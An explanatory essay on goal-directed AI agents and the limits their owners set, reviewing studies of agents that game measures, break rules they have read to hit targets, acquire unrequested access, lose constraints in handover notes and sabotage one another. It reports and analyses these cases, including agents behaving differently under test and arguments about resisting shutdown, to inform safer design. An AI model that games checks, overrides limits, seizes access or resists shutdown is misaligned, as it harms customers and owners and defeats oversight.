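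This evidence is suggestive but not strong. An inaccurate map will make some bad moves look sensible by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Altering the model's internal numbers changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so it is unclear how much the model relies on the map that the probes found.

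Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success in changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier tokens, whose output encodes the next subtask. The researchers could turn this output into a correct description of the subtask over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied the output from a run in one programming language into a run in another, the model usually carried out the first run's subtask in the second run's language.

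The model kept going back to the list in the prompt as it wrote, rather than carrying the goal along. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from that list, the model switched to the other list's subtask about 94% of the time. They point out that this counts as having a goal on theories that require only that the goal be explicitly represented whenever it affects behaviour, but not on theories that require one continuous intention. The result also gives harness designers a reason to keep the objective in the prompt throughout a long run.

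But "check for a palindrome" specifies an act, so the researchers found something closer to an instruction than an objective. The model could carry it out in different programming languages, which shows some flexibility in how it acts. The experiment doesn't show that the model would try something else if its code didn't work, and the researchers say models of this size don't reliably persist through obstacles.

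### When a test finds a goal that isn't there

Language models learn from text by people who pursue goals, so they can write "I won't stop until this page loads in 400 ms" simply because it is a likely continuation of the text. Even if a model states its goals consistently, those statements may not affect what it does.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The prompts differed only in that outcome, which the model had ranked either high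 or low.

Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. When the prompt urged the writing models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the writing models could have done better. A tester who looked only at the choices would have credited these models with goals that had no detectable effect on their work.

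The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether, though this may be a trained reaction to harmful content. The competition was also imaginary, and a model that treats the sponsor as fictional has no reason to work harder for it. The result is a reason not to infer goals from stated preferences, but it doesn't show that these models have no goals.

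Testers can also produce false positives. In Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios, the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers had to adjust the scenarios until the models did. Suppose a tester keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, because she tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and randomly chosen models.

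### When a test misses a goal

A test can also miss a goal that the tester didn't think of. Suppose an agent always chooses the shorter repair, which is the right one half the time. Its MEG score for the goal of making the page fast is 0, so a tester who measures only loading times will conclude that it has no goal. But the same choices score 0.69 for the goal of finishing early. Such a goal is plausible, since Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish in good time.

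A test can also miss a goal when nothing the system does affects whether the goal is met. MEG is always 0 in that case, so a tester who watched the cat only at empty mouseholes would find no sign that it wanted a mouse.

The hardest case is an agent that can tell when it is being tested, because it may follow one rule in tests and another in ordinary work. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited record of such an agent's behaviour may fit several objectives. Methods that infer goals from behaviour usually assume that the agent acts the same way whether or not anyone is collecting data. Repeating the test won't help if the agent recognises it every time. The tester has to make the change where the agent has no reason to expect one, for example by moving the delay from the delivery server to the pictures halfway through an ordinary job.

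## When pursuing the outcome departs from the instruction

An agent can have exactly the goal its owner gave it and still do something she would never have allowed. Suppose the shop's agent has cut the time for delivery dates to 100 ms. The rest of the checkout page takes 350 ms, including 120 ms for a fraud check that looks for stolen cards, so the whole page takes 450 ms. If the agent removes the check, the page loads in 330 ms without any change to prices or customer data, but the shop starts accepting stolen cards.

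The worry behind this example has three premises:

1. People state their goals incompletely.
2. Some effective ways of reaching a stated goal break an instruction, or a limit that nobody thought to state.
3. An agent that selects its steps by their results is drawn to whatever works best, including those ways.

If all three premises hold, such an agent will sometimes do what its user forbade or would have forbidden, and it will do so more often when the permitted methods work badly. The first premise is hard to deny. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which leaves out the size, budget and date. The fraud check illustrates the second. The third is more doubtful, because an agent could consider only the permitted steps and choose the most effective one.

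### Four ways to treat a fraud check

Agents can depart from what a user said in at least four ways, and only three of them are failures.

| Case | What the agent does | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Useful initiative | Finds that the page runs the same fraud check twice, and removes the second run | Nothing |
| Misread intent | Removes the whole check because the request didn't protect it, and reports this openly | The agent's idea of what the owner wants |
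| Gaming the outcome signal | Makes the page skip the check only when the timing script visits | The link between the script's result and the customers' wait |
| Knowingly breaking a limit | Reads that only the finance manager may switch off the check, and switches it off | The weight the agent gives to the limit |

The same reasoning can lead an agent to take useful initiative or to misread what its owner wants. If the second run exists because customers sometimes change their address after the first, removing it is a mistake. An owner who wants an agent to find improvements she didn't ask for therefore has to accept some risk of such mistakes.

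The cases also need different remedies. More information about the owner's wishes would prevent the misreading, but it wouldn't help with an agent that has read the rule and breaks it anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent nominally meets its stated objective both when it games a measure and when it breaks limits to reach a target. A user who looks only at the loading time can't tell the four cases apart.

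### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model classified them. It found 4,367 posts in which a user described an agent carrying out delegated work in a way the user didn't expect, and these posts contained 6,623 separate failures. The researchers left out cases where the agent simply wasn't able to do the task. These are some of their 23 categories:

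| Complaint about the agent | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Worked on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Passed the check but missed the point | 1.9% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |
| Started needless subagents or gave them too much access | 0.6% |
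| Kept to a plan that events had overtaken | 0.5% |

The 13.0% is the share of reported failures that were ignored instructions. It doesn't show how often agents ignore instructions across all tasks, because nobody knows how many tasks went well without a post. People also post about what annoys or surprises them, and nearly three quarters of the 4,367 posts came from three communities that focus on coding.

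Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. How often Reddit users mentioned a failure was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. The 1.9% figure for passing the check but missing the point is therefore poor evidence that gaming is rare, since a user whose tests all pass has little reason to complain.

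Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while complaints about wasted time and resources became more common. Models may have become better at following instructions, but growth in other complaints would lower this share even if they hadn't, because the shares add up to 100%.

### When the signal improves and the outcome doesn't

The shop's outcome signal is a number from a script, and an agent with no other evidence will treat anything that lowers it as success. Suppose 10% of the changes the agent might try really bring the page below 400 ms, and another 2% only bring the script's number below 400 ms. If the agent keeps trying until the number is low enough, it ends with a fake improvement one time in six. If no legitimate change can make the page that fast, the 10% falls to zero and every success the agent reports is fake. An unreachable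 target therefore makes gaming much more likely, even if the agent is no more inclined to it than before.

One Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them as tests to skip. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

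A better test makes gaming harder. If the owner timed real customers' visits, a trick aimed at the script would gain nothing. But timing visits would still not reveal a missing fraud check, because the page also loads faster for customers without it. She needs a separate test for each quality she wants to keep.

### Breaking a rule the agent has read

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces. Each model had rules in its system prompt and a performance target that was hard or impossible to meet without breaking them. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database held 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory result was 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model decided, without evidence, that those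 25 results were probably typing errors, and overwrote them with lower values.

A panel of language models judged how often each agent had intentionally broken a rule. The rates ranged from 0% of 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20, and most models were at 25% or more. Each scenario came in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only described it as desirable. Averaged over the models, demanding the result raised the rate only from about 29% to 33%, so agents can break rules to reach a target even when they aren't ordered to meet it. The researchers don't present these rates as estimates of how often agents break rules in real workplaces.

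The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is evidence against a strong reading of the third premise, because a capable agent faced the same targets and didn't break the rules to meet them. But eighty runs without a violation are still compatible with violations in up to about 9% of such scenarios.

The experiment leaves open whether agents weigh a rule differently depending on who states it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built 97 office tasks in which the agent could complete the work only by breaking a rule. The rule stood either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In half of the runs with a rule, the harness also pressed the agent to finish. It added an instruction to see the task through, and up to six times it sent the agent back to work after it stopped. Averaged over 12 open models, agents broke the rule this often:

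| Where the rule stood | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents that broke the rule had usually seen it. In 98.3% of the violations that involved a document rule and pressure to finish, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used one of the office's work tools. A model examined 98 of these runs and found that the agent had written the rule down in 87. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

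One task was to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had one. The payment software had an exception for resending money that a bank had returned. The agent stopped at first. After the harness sent it back twice, it noted that the exception was for returned payments, then used it to pay the grant anyway. When the user stated the same rule, the same model refused to pay, even after all six reminders.

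These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Lee and colleagues designed every such task so that obeying the rule meant falling short of the goal, and the agents had nobody to ask. The researchers also used a single harness and no commercial models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% for document rules under pressure. The comparison between the two positions is still fair, since only the rule's position changed. As a simple precaution, the shop owner can repeat the finance manager's rule in her own request.

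The goal commands in Codex and Claude Code also put pressure on an agent to finish, because they start one turn after another. In half of the cases where an agent broke a rule only under pressure, the instruction to see the task through was enough, and the agent broke the rule before the harness had sent it back even once.

### A penalty and a hard constraint

A simple model shows why a penalty may not protect a limit. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to the agent. It succeeds 60% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time outside them, and breaking the rules costs it a penalty *c*. The expected values are

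within the rules: 0.6 · 100 = 60

outside the rules: 0.9 · 100 − *c* = 90 − *c*.

The agent does better by breaking the rules whenever the penalty *c* is below 30. A penalty above 30 deters it on this task, but if the permitted methods succeed just 20% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 70. If the owner discovers one violation in four, the penalty for each discovered violation has to exceed 120 even on the original task. So a penalty that works on easy tasks can fail on hard ones, where the agent has the most to gain from breaking the rules.

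However, if the penalty is 1,000 and an honest attempt has more than a 6% chance of accidentally breaking a rule, the expected penalty is more than 60, and the agent does best by not attempting the task.

A hard constraint removes forbidden acts from the agent's options. The agent then picks the best permitted method, worth 60, however much it could gain by breaking the rules. As a result, it fails at 40 tasks in 100 instead of 10. A constraint makes sense when the owner would accept those extra failures to keep the limit. A penalty is more suitable for a preference she would happily trade away, such as tidy code.

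Developers face the same choice when they train a model. In Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on training methods, the argument is that a fixed penalty turns a requirement into something the model can trade against performance. Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer at all. Their example is to make cos *x* as small as possible for angles between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. With a penalty, the problem becomes to minimise

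cos *x* + *c* · sin *x*.

For any *c* below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit completely. For any *c* above 1, it is at 0°, which is far inside the limit but gives the worst possible cosine. At exactly 1 the two tie, and 30° is never the minimum. A method that raises the penalty during training while the model breaks the limit, and lowers it while the model is inside the limit, can find the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data.

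A rule in a prompt behaves more like a penalty of unknown size than a hard constraint. To impose a hard constraint, the harness has to deny the agent permission to change the fraud check. Somebody has to think of the fraud check beforehand, and denying permission would also prevent the agent from removing the needless second run.

A prohibition in a prompt can also lose its effect during a long run. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), the worst-affected model obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25. The same model kept following instructions to include something in every reply. Each reply containing the required item may prompt the model to include it again, while a reply that obeys a prohibition contains no reminder of it. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, but developers could test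 it by having the harness restate the prohibition every few turns.

### Subtasks nobody asked for

An agent may also break limits by taking on subtasks that would help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals to get more of both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), holding that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

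In the model above, suppose administrator access to the shop's servers would raise the agent's chance of success within the rules from 60% to 75%. Access would then add 15 to the agent's expected payoff, so the agent gains by obtaining it if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 15. If the objective doesn't mention access, that reduction may be close to zero. The agent can reach this result without any desire for power, because ordinary decomposition makes obtaining access a useful subtask even though the owner didn't grant it.

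How far the agent would go depends on the goal. An agent told to make a page load as fast as possible always has some reason to add another server. It has much less reason to if the target is 400 ms, although more resources could still make it surer that it has met the target. Budgets and stopping rules reduce the incentive further, provided the agent can't change them.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, takes Omohundro to be arguing that for goal-seeking systems the goal always justifies the means. The "always" is the weak point, because the argument establishes that resources are useful for most goals, but a useful subgoal is worth pursuing only if nothing else the agent values counts against it. The complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected from everyday use concern smaller matters than a robot that resists shutdown,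 including agents that started unnecessary subagents, gave them excessive permissions, or bypassed a security control to continue their work.

### How a limit disappears down a chain of agents

When an orchestrator delegates, an agent may break a limit that never reached it. The finance manager's rule could change like this:

1. **Handbook:** Nobody may switch off the fraud check without the finance manager's approval.
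2. **Orchestrator's brief:** Speed up the payment step. Finance may want to know about changes to the fraud check.
3. **Subagent's brief to another subagent:** Remove slow steps before payment.

When the third agent removes the check, it disobeys none of its instructions. The first agent read the rule that forbids this but never touched the check. Each agent could defend its own actions, even though the team has broken the rule.

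Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this loss of force "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, a rule against deleting anything outside a particular folder becomes a request to clean up irrelevant files. In another, permission to inspect a system becomes permission to edit it.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often handover notes between agents lose a condition on an action, and how often a forbidden action follows. In each simulated office task, a reviewing agent first correctly identified an unmet condition, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handover note, and another agent chose an action from the note without seeing the original rules. When the note kept the condition intact, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of shortening, 97.2% of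 notes no longer made the action depend on the condition, and agents took a forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. Notes that left the problem for somebody else to settle lost the condition less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8% of runs).

Many of the damaged notes still mentioned the missing approval. One described the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. Restoring the fact that approval was missing only lowered the rate at which agents took a forbidden action from 81.2% to 73.4%. Adding an explicit label that the work had to stop lowered it to zero. A brief for the shop's subagent should therefore include the instruction "do not switch off the fraud check", and not just the fact that "finance hasn't approved changes to the fraud check".

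The experiment exaggerates how readily an agent ignores a problem, because Sun and colleagues instructed the agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. It is better evidence of what information is lost in notes. They also left a set of damaged notes unrepaired and told the receiving agent to check whether it had authorisation. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The next agent to rely on the same note would still lack the rule, so a good result in one run can hide a fault that causes trouble in another.

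Subagents can also fail to report the limits they run into. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website because the site didn't allow automated visitors. It didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same obstacle. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system in which every brief has to explain why the subtask matters, what is known and uncertain, and what other agents have tried. An orchestrator could include everything on that list and still omit the rule about the fraud check, so briefs need a separate item for limits.

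### Three agents and one server

An instruction that is harmless alone can cause damage when another agent has a different one. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to convert a program on a shared machine from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew about the others at the start. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

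All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, where one agent locks the others out;
- passivity, where all but one refuse to go on;
- truce, where all of them agree on a way to end the conflict;
- not settled within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

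Mythos 5 didn't behave well throughout, despite the 98%. In some runs with Mythos 5 and others with Mythos Preview, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

Sabotage here mostly results from agents misreading the user's intent, since someone who wants a program in Rust presumably doesn't want colleagues locked out of their accounts. But some agents recognized the potential harm. One Mythos Preview agent noted that cutting off the others' access could hurt real colleagues, and considered doing it anyway because the alternative was an endless fight.

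Some of the peaceful endings also departed from the instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over whose version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their users' tasks. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The result may have been sensible, but two of the three users had never agreed to let a contest decide. In many of the other truces, the agents asked a human to decide.

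### Fuller objectives, questions and obedience

Treating limits as part of the objective partly answers this worry. If a fast page without a fraud check has no value to the owner, a correctly stated objective gives it no value, and an agent pursuing that objective has no reason to remove the check. This is why the third premise doesn't apply to every agent. But the owner left out the fraud check because she didn't think of it, and she can't list everything she would mind losing. Even if her objective were complete, the agent would need a signal that reflects all of it, since it can respond only to what it can observe. And if she adds enough rules about how the agent may work, she is writing instructions again.

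Agents can also ask when they are unsure. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that the owner would let it remove the fraud check. Removing it gains 30 if she agrees and loses 200 if she doesn't, while a question costs 5 in delay:

remove it without asking: 0.8 · 30 − 0.2 · 200 = −16

ask first: 0.8 · 30 − 5 = 19.

Asking is clearly better. At 99% confidence, however, removing the check without asking is worth 27.7 and asking only 24.7. An overconfident agent therefore skips the questions it most needs to ask, and several of the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were very overconfident about their own work. Being able to ask also doesn't stop an agent that already knows the answer is no. Asking requires someone who is available and authorized to decide, and an owner who starts a run at night may be neither. If the agent asks about every file, she may start approving its requests without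 reading them.

A third reply is that rigid obedience fails users too. An agent that carried out the owner's five original commands and stopped would leave her with a slow page, and one that waited for permission at every step would save her little work. Reddit users complain about agents that ask too many questions or stick to outdated plans, though far less often than they complain about ignored instructions. This is a good reason to let agents drop steps that don't help, but a poor one to let them drop limits, because limits usually protect something other than the goal the steps serve.

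The limit may also protect someone other than the user. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the user had no authority to lift the rule, because that authority belonged to an approver, a customer or a legal department. An agent would have had no right to finish the work on the user's behalf, even if it understood her perfectly.
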